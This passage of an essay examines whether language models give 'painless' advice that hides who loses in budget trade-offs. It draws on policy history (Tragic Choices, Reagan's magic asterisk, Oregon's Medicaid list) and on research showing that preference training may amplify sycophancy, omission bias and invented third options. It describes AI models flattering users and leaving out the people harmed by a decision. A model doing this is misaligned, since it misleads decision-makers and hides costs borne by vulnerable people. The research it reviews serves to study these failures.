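Robert, the hospital director, was making the decision himself, and his critics had nothing at stake. A language model that compares two closures at an official's request is only advising. Observers might blame it less because it has no power to close anything. But they might find a machine that puts numbers on human lives even more disturbing than a hospital director who does.

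Participants disapproved of Robert when he decided quickly between the two boys, and a model can answer a tragic question within seconds. People may not expect a program to agonise, though, and Tetlock and colleagues' results can't show whether a fast answer from one would seem callous.

How quickly people judge a trade-off seems to have little effect on their judgment. In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, a 2023 experiment, some participants had to judge morally troubling scenarios quickly and others had to wait before answering. The two groups' judgments were nearly the same. This makes it doubtful that an official could calm an angry audience just by giving it more time to think.

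Stakes may matter more. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, note that most research on sacred values used low-stakes settings, where people lose nothing by insisting that a value is beyond price. They argue that people must become more willing to compromise as the stakes rise, because nobody has unlimited resources for every sacred cause. Participants who condemned Robert for thinking about $1,000,000 didn't have to find the money, but the county board does.

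*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to AI advice. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with an assistant, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then answered a version of the war dilemma with five options. At first, 61% chose one of the three intermediate options, so compromise was common here too.

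The assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answers, at about the same rate for the robot (20 of 41) as for the human (10 of 21). Next, the assistant recommended protecting civilians at the soldiers' expense, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answers.

These cadets didn't reject an adviser for recommending that one group die to save a larger one. But they were military students considering an imaginary war, and they knew the assistant well. Every cadet heard the two recommendations in the same order, and some may have changed their answers because they thought they were supposed to. Tossell and colleagues measured whether the advice changed the cadets' choices, but not whether it made them angry or less willing to consult the assistant again.

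The drug experiment suggests that officials may even find a frank model useful. Its accountable participants were glad to hand the decision to an agency that specialised in costs and benefits. An official who dreads choosing between the day centre and the minibus might likewise welcome a program that recommends one, because she could tell the families that the recommendation wasn't hers. However, this would also let her avoid responsibility for the closure.

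She might also want different things in private and in public. Alone at her desk, she needs to know who would lose and by how much, so a frank answer could be a relief, but the same answer might worry her if she expected to read it aloud on Thursday. An experiment that asked people how much they liked an AI's answer would miss this difference unless it also told them who else would hear it.

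## How policy advisers hide or state who loses

The finance officer may want one account of the closure for herself and another for the families, and governments have long been in the same position. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt studied how societies ration things such as kidney dialysis, exemption from wartime service and permission to have children. They found that societies often hide the rationing, and thought there were some good reasons for this.

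### Two decisions and their disguises

Calabresi and Bobbitt distinguish deciding how much of something to supply from deciding who gets it. For example, a government decides how many dialysis machines to buy, and then somebody has to choose the patients. People argue mostly about the choice of patients and treat the number of machines as fixed, although the government could have bought more. The officer's county has already decided the supply by leaving $600,000 for two services that together cost $1.2 million, and on Thursday the board will discuss only which one to close.

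Several ways of allocating a scarce good make it harder to see that anyone has decided who goes without. If the state leaves allocation to a market, people who can't pay go without, but no official has turned them away. If it holds a lottery, nobody has to say whose life matters more.

Another method is to use juries, in the broad sense of citizens who decide case by case and needn't give reasons. In the early 1960s a dialysis centre in Seattle let an anonymous committee of seven, including a minister, a banker and a housewife, choose its patients. They considered applicants' jobs, dependants and standing in the community. After *Life* magazine described the committee in 1962, critics objected that its members were choosing people like themselves. David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier argued in 1968 that a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau would have had little chance of being chosen.

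Expert criteria can hide who loses even more effectively, because they make a refusal sound like a medical fact. *The Painful Prescription* (1984), by Henry Aaron and William Schwartz, describes how British doctors, who had far fewer dialysis places than American doctors, often let older patients believe nothing could be done for them. Many of these patients would have been treated in the United States.

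Calabresi and Bobbitt defend disguise because a society can't easily declare life priceless and also announce that it let someone die to save money. If it does both in public, people may start to value life less. Hiding the contradiction helps them keep the value and act on it in other cases. Calabresi still held a version of this view decades later. A Cato Institute review of *The Future of Law and Economics* describes what Calabresi calls moral costs, meaning the offence people take at pricing life or limb. Calabresi thinks people put up with the huge expense of injury lawsuits because pricing lives more directly would offend them more.

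The main objection is that people can't challenge a decision they can't see. A British patient who was told that dialysis wouldn't suit him had no reason to write to his member of parliament about the number of machines. Calabresi and Bobbitt describe societies switching methods as people notice what each one hides, and they end their book by defending honesty. The United States made such a switch in 1972, when Congress extended Medicare to nearly everyone with kidney failure. Committees no longer had to select dialysis patients, but people with other expensive diseases got no comparable guarantee.

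### The magic asterisk

Budgets can hide who loses more simply, by counting savings that nobody has found. In February 1981 President Reagan proposed tax cuts of $53.9 billion for the next fiscal year and spending cuts of $41.4 billion, according to *Budget Policy* (Poterba, Stockman and Schultze, 1994). He also wanted to spend more on defence. Muris quotes the memoir of David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, who recalled that the printed figures still showed a balanced budget by 1984.

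The figures depended on $44 billion of savings in later years that had no source. According to The Hill, these were labelled "future savings to be proposed", and leading Republican senators struggled with this part of the plan. The majority leader, Howard Baker, said he was tempted to mark the sum with a "magic asterisk", then decided that it was their only choice. The World Economic Forum's *Four magic tricks for fiscal conservatives* (2012) quotes Stockman's version, in which the label was "Future savings to be identified" and his own team invented the asterisk because it had run out of time.

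The asterisk was an invented third option with a figure attached. It appeared to reconcile lower taxes, a bigger army and a balanced budget without cutting anyone's benefits.

Analysts could count who would lose from the cuts that the administration did specify. Washington Monthly (1981) reported an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, that 649,000 poor and near-poor families would lose an average of 16% of their spendable income. It also cited a University of Chicago study, which found that families could absorb each cut alone but that many couldn't pay their monthly expenses once the cuts were combined. An adviser can therefore hide a loss even with accurate figures, by presenting the cuts one at a time. Nobody could make such an estimate for the $44 billion in cuts left unspecified, so no group had a reason to protest.

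Later that year the Congressional Budget Office (1981) projected a deficit of about $50 billion for 1984, even if Congress made the cuts it hadn't yet specified. In October Stockman conceded that the goal of balancing the budget by 1984 was seriously behind schedule, as NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan Budget plan in peril* reported. In December Congress reaffirmed its budget totals, though it understood that they were no longer valid. Winters (1981), an analyst at the Library of Congress, explained that members couldn't agree on the real outlook. The 1984 deficit was $185 billion.

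Missing savings explain only part of that. At a 1990 conference, Stockman blamed much of it on the administration's economic forecast, which overestimated national output over five years by more than $2 trillion. The Congressional Budget Office's forecast was $1.7 trillion too high. Even the specified cuts saved less than promised. Officials recorded $35 billion in savings, but Stockman later put the permanent savings at under $20 billion, and $3 billion of the original figure came from moving the national oil reserve off the budget. Naming a cut doesn't guarantee the savings, but it lets people check whether they appear.

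Politicians have kept using the device. In 2010 the Simpson-Bowles deficit-reduction commission recommended precise limits on spending growth without saying where the cuts would fall. The partnerships in the finance officer's draft would also leave the county's cuts unspecified, and unlike the commission's limits, they don't come with a figure.

### Oregon publishes its line

In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and put the money towards basic care for many more people. That December Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died while his family was raising money for a bone marrow transplant, and the case drew national attention.

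John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who led the state senate and later became governor, argued that Oregon was already rationing care by leaving many poor people out of Medicaid, and that television didn't show those people. Heatherington, in *History of the Prioritized List*, told legislators that a central aim of the 1989 reform was to stop the state from dropping groups of people whenever the budget was tight. The new law extended Medicaid to Oregonians below the federal poverty line and tied their benefits to a ranked list of treatments. *The Prioritized List* sets out the principles behind the law, which included clear accountability for "the human consequences of funding decisions".

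A commission ranks pairs of conditions and treatments in a list, and actuaries estimate the cost of covering everything down to each line. The legislature decides how far down the list to fund, but it can't move a favoured treatment up. In Calabresi and Bobbitt's terms, the legislature decides how much to supply, the commission decides who gets it, and both decide in public.

The commission's 1990 draft ranked treatments with a formula that compared costs with benefits, and it put some dental caps just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can kill. The commissioners threw out that order and regrouped the treatments, partly by hand. In 1991 they published a ranked list of 709 treatments, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587. Patients whose treatments fell below the cutoff included people with alcoholic cirrhosis who needed liver transplants and the most premature babies.

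Those patients had defenders because anyone could look up who they were. According to The Lund Report, an Oregon health news service, critics called the list rationing and said it discriminated against people with rare diseases. Others, including then-Senator Al Gore, objected that it rationed care only for the poor. In 1992 the federal government refused permission, partly because the commission had used a telephone survey about quality of life that might have undervalued the lives of disabled people. Oregon removed the survey results from the ranking, won approval in 1993 and started using the list in 1994.

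By 1995 the reform had brought coverage to 120,000 people who wouldn't otherwise have had it, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*. The losses were smaller than critics had feared. In *Rationing medical care* (2001), Jonathan Oberlander, Theodore Marmor and Lawrence Jacobs reported that refusing treatments below the line saved only about 2% of the programme's costs in its first five years. They argued that publishing the list made it politically harder to take treatments away, so the state had to raise much of the money in other ways, such as taxing cigarettes. A supporter of the list told The Lund Report that it has saved billions, which is hard to reconcile with the early figures.

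Even with the list, Oregon dropped people. When money ran short after 2002, the state charged many of the newly insured higher premiums and then closed enrolment, and by 2008 only 18,000 of them were left. That year it held a lottery for about 10,000 more places, and around 90,000 people entered. An adviser who reported only which treatments the list left uncovered would have missed most of the people who lost out.

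The list may not last much longer. Oregon agreed with the federal Medicaid agency in 2022 to phase out the arrangement, and the current funding line, at 470, runs to December 31, 2026. The line hasn't moved since 2012, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project*, and no other state uses such a system. COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025) reports that six of the 11 members of a state work group voted to keep the list if the law allowed. A bill to replace the list had stalled by February 2026, according to The Lund Report's *Rewrite of state's health care rationing law stalls in Salem* (2026).

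That bill would have based coverage on "medical necessity" instead of a funding line. That might have been better for patients whose unusual conditions don't fit the list well, though Oregon already makes exceptions for individuals and for everyone under 21. But it would also have brought back an expert criterion. A patient below the line today can learn that the legislature chose not to pay for her treatment. Under the bill, she might have heard only that she didn't need it.

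### "Win-win" in conservation

In international conservation, aid agencies and wildlife charities have for decades promoted projects meant to protect nature and reduce local poverty at the same time. McShane, Hirsch and colleagues (2011) argue in *Hard choices* that such projects rarely achieve both. A 2005 review of work supported by the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, found that hopes of a win-win were unrealistic in most cases. Most of the fund's biodiversity projects restricted how people could use land, forests or fisheries, so at least some of those people lost income. Many projects also promoted ecotourism or other new work, which McShane and colleagues take as a tacit admission that someone was losing out.

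Conservationists may promise that nobody will lose because it helps them win funding, not simply because they are naive. Aid agencies hesitate to fund conservation unless it also reduces poverty, so people who know about the downsides may leave them out of grant applications. If the project disappoints, the local people who lost out usually have no way to hold anyone to account, so conservationists can make the same promise in the next application.

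McShane and colleagues use biofuels in Peru as their main example. Supporters presented the crops as good for the government, the climate and local jobs, but growing them has led to disputes over land and worries about food and scarce water. McShane and colleagues also cite a World Bank report that attributed 70% to 75% of the rise in world food prices between January 2002 and June 2008 to biofuels and their side effects. Looking only at the communities near a plantation would miss people elsewhere who struggled to buy food in that period.

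Overpromising can eventually hurt the people who do it. Hirsch (2011) writes that promising gains without losses attracts funding and support, but that trust can erode once people experience losses they weren't told to expect.

Other conservationists put more effort into finding joint gains. Kareiva and Marvier (2012) make human well-being a key goal of what they call conservation science. Fisher (2012) wants the field to get better at recognising where trade-offs are small, since some logged forests recover well and some farming methods do less damage than others. McShane and colleagues could accept this, because they call win-wins exceptional, not impossible. They rely mostly on other researchers' case studies, which can't establish how rare the exceptions are. A claim like Fisher's can at least be tested by checking whether a particular forest is growing back.

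### Avoiding blame

One explanation for much of this behaviour comes from R. Kent Weaver, who argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. To avoid blame, politicians may keep an issue off the agenda, pass the decision to someone else, find a scapegoat or join whichever side is winning.

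Weaver also lists two tactics that resemble invented third options. Politicians can redefine an issue by developing new options that spread or obscure the losses, as the Reagan administration did with its asterisk. They can also spend more so that no group has to lose yet, which works only while they can find the money.

Passing a decision to someone else isn't always evasive. Oregon's legislators left the ranking to a commission, but they still voted openly on where to draw the line. Hiding losses can be a response to opponents as much as to voters. *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver, 2013) describes how politicians' attacks on each other tend to end in stalemate. A table showing who loses would give opponents material for such attacks.

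But politicians may be overestimating the danger. Voters punish governments for cutting welfare benefits, but they seem to reward expansions by about as much, so a government that pairs a cut with an improvement elsewhere may lose little support. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that elected leaders who accepted blame in a crisis kept more support than those who deflected it. Accepting blame after a crisis is easier than announcing in advance who will lose a service, so the finding should encourage the county board only modestly.

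### What the profession asks for

Professional standards are much less tolerant of disguise than politics is. Eugene Bardach's *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis*, a standard textbook, sets out eight steps, from defining the problem to telling the story. The sixth is to confront the trade-offs. Before that, the analyst has to predict what each option would do, with numbers where possible, and compare the results. For the county, the comparison could start like this:

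| People who lose the service | Close the day centre | Close the minibus | Run both at half capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with dementia | 140 | 0 | 70 |
| Dialysis patients | 0 | 90 | 45 |

Bardach wants analysts to say what people would give up by moving from one option to another. If the board moves from closing the minibus to running both services at half capacity, 45 patients keep their ride and 70 people lose their place at the day centre. An adviser who called this change "a balanced approach" would give the board neither figure. The table still needs a row for the families who would have to provide care, and it doesn't show how much worse it is to miss dialysis than to miss the day centre.

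Bardach also wants analysts to ask why nobody is already using an option that looks too good. The test is named after an old joke about an economist who walks past a $20 bill on the pavement because he assumes that if it were real, someone would have picked it up.

The Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, tells officials to consider how costs and benefits fall on different groups, and to correct for planners' tendency to be too optimistic about costs and timing. Its 2022 edition includes a way to give more weight to gains and losses for people with lower incomes. Officials divide the median income by the group's income and raise the result to the power of 1.3. For households on half the median income, the weight is 2 to the power of 1.3, or about 2.46, so a loss of £100 counts as about £246. For households on twice the median, it counts as about £41.

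Weighting changes which plans look best, but a weighted total doesn't show who loses. A plan can have a high total and still take £100 from every poor household in one town, so the minister needs to see the effects on each group as well as the total.

In 2023 the Biden administration rewrote Circular A-4, which tells US federal agencies how to analyse regulations, and allowed them to give more weight to a poor family's loss than to a rich family's. The Trump administration restored the 2003 version in January 2025. Under both versions, agencies are supposed to describe separately how benefits and costs fall on different parts of the population.

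### Whether anyone will ask again

A practical adviser might reply that these standards are fine for textbooks, but that an official who hears about losers at every meeting will start consulting someone more agreeable. The adviser then has no influence, and the people who lose are no better off. McShane and colleagues accept that conservation groups face this risk, because so much of their funding depends on promising win-wins.

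Stockman's career gives some support to both sides. In November 1981 *The Atlantic* published his doubts about the budget, including his admission that none of the people involved really understood the numbers, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *He Had a Word for It*. Reagan refused his offer to resign, but Stockman compared their lunch that day to a visit to the woodshed. He seems to have lost much of his influence over general economic policy for a while. Yet by 1985 he had run the Office of Management and Budget longer than anyone else since it was created in 1970, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stockman the Survivor*. But he had embarrassed the president publicly after helping to sell the plan, and an adviser who raises the same doubts earlier and in private may get a better reception.

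A candid adviser can leave out people who might be only slightly inconvenienced. Listing 30 minor losers can hide the two groups that matter almost as well as listing nobody. The finance officer's adviser could cover the main losses in two sentences and spend the rest of the memo on how to reduce them. The adviser can also let the officer word the public announcement, as long as it isn't false and the board has seen the figures.

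Some governments protect candid advisers by making it hard to stop consulting them. Congress set up the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 to have its own figures, and in 1981 the office could point out the unspecified cuts without the White House's approval. In Britain, the senior civil servant in charge of a department's spending must object if a minister's plan is poor value for money or isn't feasible. The minister can still go ahead, but only by giving a written direction, which the government normally publishes. The civil servant keeps the job, and the minister takes responsibility for the decision.

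A consultant the county can replace next year has no such protection. The officer can provide a little by asking every adviser, in writing, to state who would be worse off under each option. Advisers who name the losers are then doing what she asked, and she has a reason to consult someone else if they leave the answer blank.

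## How training may reward painless advice

A consultant who upsets a county board by saying who would lose from a plan may not get another contract. Training could have much the same effect on a language model, because developers adjust the model towards answers that judges prefer. Whether it does depends on what the judges prefer, which researchers understand less well than how the training works.

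### From a mild preference to a strong habit

Preference training usually starts with pairs of answers to the same question. Judges pick the one they prefer, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the judges' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, then

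P(a is preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

This is the logistic function of r(a) minus r(b). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and the chance approaches 100% as a's lead grows.

Suppose judges compare the partnership reply with a candid one that recommends closing the day centre and mentions the 140 people who would lose it. If 60% of judges prefer the partnership reply, a figure assumed here for illustration, the formula gives a score gap equal to the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.405.

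Developers next train the language model to maximise its answers' scores minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens if this training finds the best possible balance between the two. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) In the county's case, training would multiply the odds of the partnership reply by e raised to the power of the score gap divided by the penalty weight. With a penalty weight of 0.1, that is e^4.05, or about 58. A model that initially wrote each reply equally often would end up writing about 58 partnership replies for every candid one, although 40% of the judges had preferred the candid one.

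The result is sensitive to the assumed numbers. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the odds would be only 2.25 to 1. If the starting model wrote the partnership reply just 1% of the time, training with a weight of 0.1 would raise that to about 37%. And if 60% of judges preferred the candid reply, the same training would favour that reply by 58 to 1.

Shapira and colleagues also point out that a majority preference isn't always enough for training to favour an answer. For example, judges might compare one painless answer with ten candid ones, preferring the painless answer 60% of the time against nine of them but choosing the tenth candid answer over it 98% of the time. The painless answer would win 54% of all comparisons, yet its score would be slightly below the candid answers' average and far below that of the best one. Training would push the model towards the best candid answer, provided the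 starting model could write it.

Real training also stops short of the ideal balance, and reward models make mistakes, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than the formula implies. Developers can counteract the effect by lowering the scores of answers they want to discourage. Subtracting 0.405 from the score of every painless answer would restore even odds in the county example. But a program would have to recognise painless answers, and a crude one would penalise a proposal for kidney exchange as heavily as a paragraph about partnerships.

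### What the judges prefer

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they produced 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more replies, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

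So the mechanism works as described, at least for agreement with false beliefs. But the reward models scored corrections higher on most questions, and a factual error is easier to spot than a plan's lack of funding. None of these comparisons tested a painless answer to an allocation dilemma against a candid one.

Judges may prefer the painless answer. A judge comparing two replies about a county she has never visited can't check whether any charity has $600,000 a year to spare, and she won't have to answer to the board if none does. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports Myers and Everett's finding that people trust AI moral advisers less when the advice is utilitarian. People might also distrust a recommendation to close one service because the other keeps more people alive. However, many of the military cadets who heard a robot recommend sacrificing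 civilians to minimise deaths took its advice. An adviser can also be candid without being utilitarian, for example by recommending a lottery and naming the losers.

Who rates the answers may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that training produces more sycophancy when the people who wrote the questions also rate the answers, because they share whatever mistaken belief the question contains. By the same reasoning, an official who dreads announcing a closure might rate the partnership reply more generously than a stranger would.

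### More inaction and more "no"

Better evidence that training can change moral advice comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and others set an action's benefits against a moral rule.

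Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do more good, and the models showed more of it than people did. One question was about a job that someone hates but that helps a lot of people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option in such cases about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

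The models also tended to answer "no" regardless of what it meant. In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, Cheung and colleagues asked about doing something and, separately, about not doing it. The wording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models say "yes" too readily and independently found a tendency to answer "no", even where "no" signalled agreement.

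To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only learned to predict text, one had gone through the further training that makes a chatbot, and a third, called Centaur, had learned from psychology experiment data. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. This is good evidence that chatbot training caused them in Llama, but weaker evidence about preference training in particular. Developers also train chatbots to imitate example answers, and either step could be responsible.

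Together, these two biases could have much the same effect as a habit of inventing third options. If the finance officer asks "Should we close the day centre?" and later "Should we close the minibus?", a model that leans towards inaction and towards "no" may answer "no" both times. It could give sensible reasons each time and invent no partners, yet the two answers would commit the county to spending $1.2 million when it has $600,000. Asking "Which one should close?" avoids this problem.

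### Sparing the user's feelings

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a test that measures how far models go to protect the self-image of the person asking. They gave eight models 3,027 open-ended questions about personal problems and had GPT-4o label the models' replies and people's replies to the same questions. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared.

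| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggesting only steps that leave the situation unchanged | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

The third row is closest to the county's problem. In one example, a user describes a partner whose every word seems to be a lie. A human respondent advised ending the relationship, while GPT-4o suggested open communication and professional help. Those steps can be worthwhile, but like a task force on adult services, they let the person asking put off the choice.

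The last row suggests the opposite. A model that proposes partnerships is rejecting the officer's assumption that one service must close, so ELEPHANT would probably score the response as challenging her framing. If models accept the framing of 90% of personal questions, they can't be proposing a way out of every dilemma. They may treat budgets differently from relationships, or accept what users say about other people and question only what users say about their own options.

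Cheng and colleagues also used posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. On average, the models cleared the user in 42% of the cases where the forum had found the user at fault, ranging from 18% to 65% across models. One user had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate. The reply flattered the user and, in doing so, left out whoever would have to collect the bags.

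The human answers aren't a perfect standard. Cheng and colleagues treat the forum's verdicts as correct, although they don't claim the same for people's replies to the open-ended questions. Strangers on a forum can be blunt because they will never meet the person they are advising, and a model could reasonably be kinder. But the researchers also applied ELEPHANT to datasets that developers use for preference training, and found that the preferred answers tended to be more sycophantic. This links sycophancy to training more directly than comparing finished models could, though only for personal advice.

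ELEPHANT has since changed. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), which applies it to romantic advice, lists four dimensions: validation, indirectness, framing and moral judgment. The list no longer has a separate entry for suggesting steps that change nothing, which makes it less useful for studying invented third options.

The models in the first ELEPHANT study are also old, and newer ones that reason before they answer may be more frank. Murthy and colleagues tested how models would describe a friend's bad cake. People who want to be both kind and informative tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing", which spares the baker's feelings but still conveys that the cake is bad. The reasoning versions of the models put more weight on being informative than on being kind. Instructions also shifted this balance, more sharply in models than in people. An official who asks for frankness may therefore get more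 of it, although the cake test involved no budget and only the baker's feelings were at stake.

### Pleasant words in the training text

Some of these habits may begin before any judge compares two answers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines a small Llama 3.1 model before and after chatbot training. Parts of the model already carried a user's stated opinion into its answer before that training. The training amplified them, and the ten that were strongest before it had more than twice as much effect afterwards. In Cheung and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, the omission bias appeared only after chatbot training. Both results concern the Llama 3.1 family, so habits in the same family of models can have different origins.

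Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, attribute the business strategies that models favor to the pleasant or unpleasant associations of words in the training text. They expect "collaborate" to appear repeatedly in models' advice, whether or not the company's problem calls for it.

This would explain the county's "innovative partnerships" well, but it is only a proposal. The reported experiments varied the company, the instructions and the order of the options. A direct test would keep the strategy fixed and change only the words, for example by calling the same arrangement either "a partnership with a local charity" or "handing the service to an outside contractor". The order of the options also had a considerable effect on some choices, which pleasant associations can't explain. *CLEAR* (2025) cites several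 studies that found model-written text more positive in tone than human text, but preference training could have caused that too.

Studies of reward models offer partial support. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words such as "love" and "wonder" scored well, as expected for that question. The models drew finer distinctions among positive words than among negative ones, but this reversed when the question was negative. They were therefore responding to the question and not just rewarding cheerful words.

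A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced some of these preferences to the text that models learn from first. It compared reward models built on Google's Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama. In one pair, made by the same developer with the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". The starting models already differed in this way before any preference training. When the researchers trained their own reward models, the difference was hard to remove even with a lot of preference data.

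The reward model scores answers in place of the judges, so a bias from its pretraining can affect which answers win, even if the judges don't share it. In Gemma-based reward models, half of the ten top-scoring words on average were about relationships, such as "Compassion" and "Harmony". A preference for such words could plausibly extend to advice in which nobody loses. But these were one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so they are weak evidence of how the models would score a paragraph about dialysis transport.

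### A machine built to win agreement

General chatbots learn to win approval as a side effect of training, but some systems are designed to produce agreement. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine to help small groups find common ground. Group members first write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts possible group statements, perhaps 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these rankings like votes in an election to choose a winner. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

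The Habermas Machine, then, optimises predicted endorsement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts that more than 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who include some of its designers, review the results in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* and write that groups were less divided after the process. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minorities extra weight.

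A statement can win such an election by leaving out who would lose a service. Suppose five residents discuss the county's decision. Two want to keep the day centre, two want to keep the minibus, and the fifth uses neither. They rank three draft statements: close the minibus, close the day centre, or "protect our most vulnerable residents and explore every way of keeping both services". The first four residents each rank the vague statement second, behind the one that saves their own service, and the fifth ranks it first. It beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze method, the voting rule that the Habermas Machine used. All five may be content with it, but the board still has only $600,000 and has to close one of the services.

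How often this happens is unknown, because the published results cover endorsement, not whether statements name who would lose. The round of criticism offers some protection, since a resident can object that the statement doesn't say which service will close. But Tessler and colleagues warn that the system may be less accurate at predicting the preferences of people who struggle to express themselves, which would be a serious problem for a day centre that serves people with dementia. They also worry that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements. The system doesn't supply facts either. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it looks for common ground among people who are already informed, so five residents who don't know the budget won't learn it from the system.

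Later proposals take the idea further. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would then combine the tables' statements in two more rounds. Anyone could inspect the statements at each level, but an objection from one table would reach the board only if both rounds kept it. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying take so much of their time. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with genuine deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be structured to reach consensus.

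People can endorse a rule while knowing that it may leave them worse off. Tessler and colleagues open their paper with the reform of kidney allocation in the United States, where patients, doctors and advocates spent years arguing over a new formula that could move some patients down the list. Yet even here, the researchers mention better health for more people and wide praise, but not that some patients must now wait longer unless the formula also increased the supply of kidneys.

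### When a third option is simply good advice

A simpler explanation is that models propose third options because such options are usually a good idea. Unlike the other explanations, it doesn't assume that something has gone wrong. Most people who ask a chatbot to choose between two things aren't facing an allocation dilemma. Someone torn between two job offers, for example, can ask one employer for better terms, and a judge is right to prefer an answer that points this out. People also chose third options in about 61% of the dilemmas in MoralAltDataset, so the preference can arise without reward-model training.

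Romasanta and colleagues report that when ChatGPT didn't have to choose between advising a company to be the cheapest and advising it to be the most distinctive, it frequently recommended both. They call this the "hybrid trap", because a company that tries to be both often ends up as neither. The same recommendation would be good advice for a firm that can afford both strategies.

A possible explanation between these two is that judges reward third options for good reasons in ordinary cases, and the model learns to offer them even in cases where none exists. The finance officer would then get the partnership reply even though no judge had preferred an answer for being painless.

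An experiment could separate these explanations by varying two facts and keeping the rest of the question the same. The first is whether a third option exists. Half the messages would mention an unspent state transport grant, and the other half would say that every grant has closed and every possible partner has refused in writing. The second is whether anyone gets hurt. Some versions would concern dialysis and dementia care, and others two office software packages that cost the same as those services. The model would answer freely, and people who know the budget would count the proposals the county couldn't carry out.

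If models propose third options because such options are good advice, they should mention the grant when it exists and stop proposing options when the message rules them all out. If they are carrying over a habit from ordinary cases, they should keep inventing options even then, about as often for software as for dialysis. If training has taught them to avoid painful answers, they should invent options more often when patients would lose something. People should answer the same questions for comparison.

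Even a clear result would not show which stage of training was responsible. To find out, researchers would need to test the same model after it has learned to imitate example answers, then again during and after preference training. If the rate of painless advice rose during preference training, that would support the explanation that judges reward it. If the rate was already high before preference training, the example answers or the original training text would be more likely causes.

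## Testing and improving candour about costs

If the county wanted to know which model is most candid about who loses, the closest existing test would be *MOREBENCH* (2025), which scores how models reason about 1,000 moral scenarios. In some scenarios, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI system has to act on its own. For example, one system could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

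Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the reasoning, with at least 20 for each scenario. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful. A model's score on a scenario is

score = 100 × (total weight of the criteria it satisfies) / (total weight of all the criteria)

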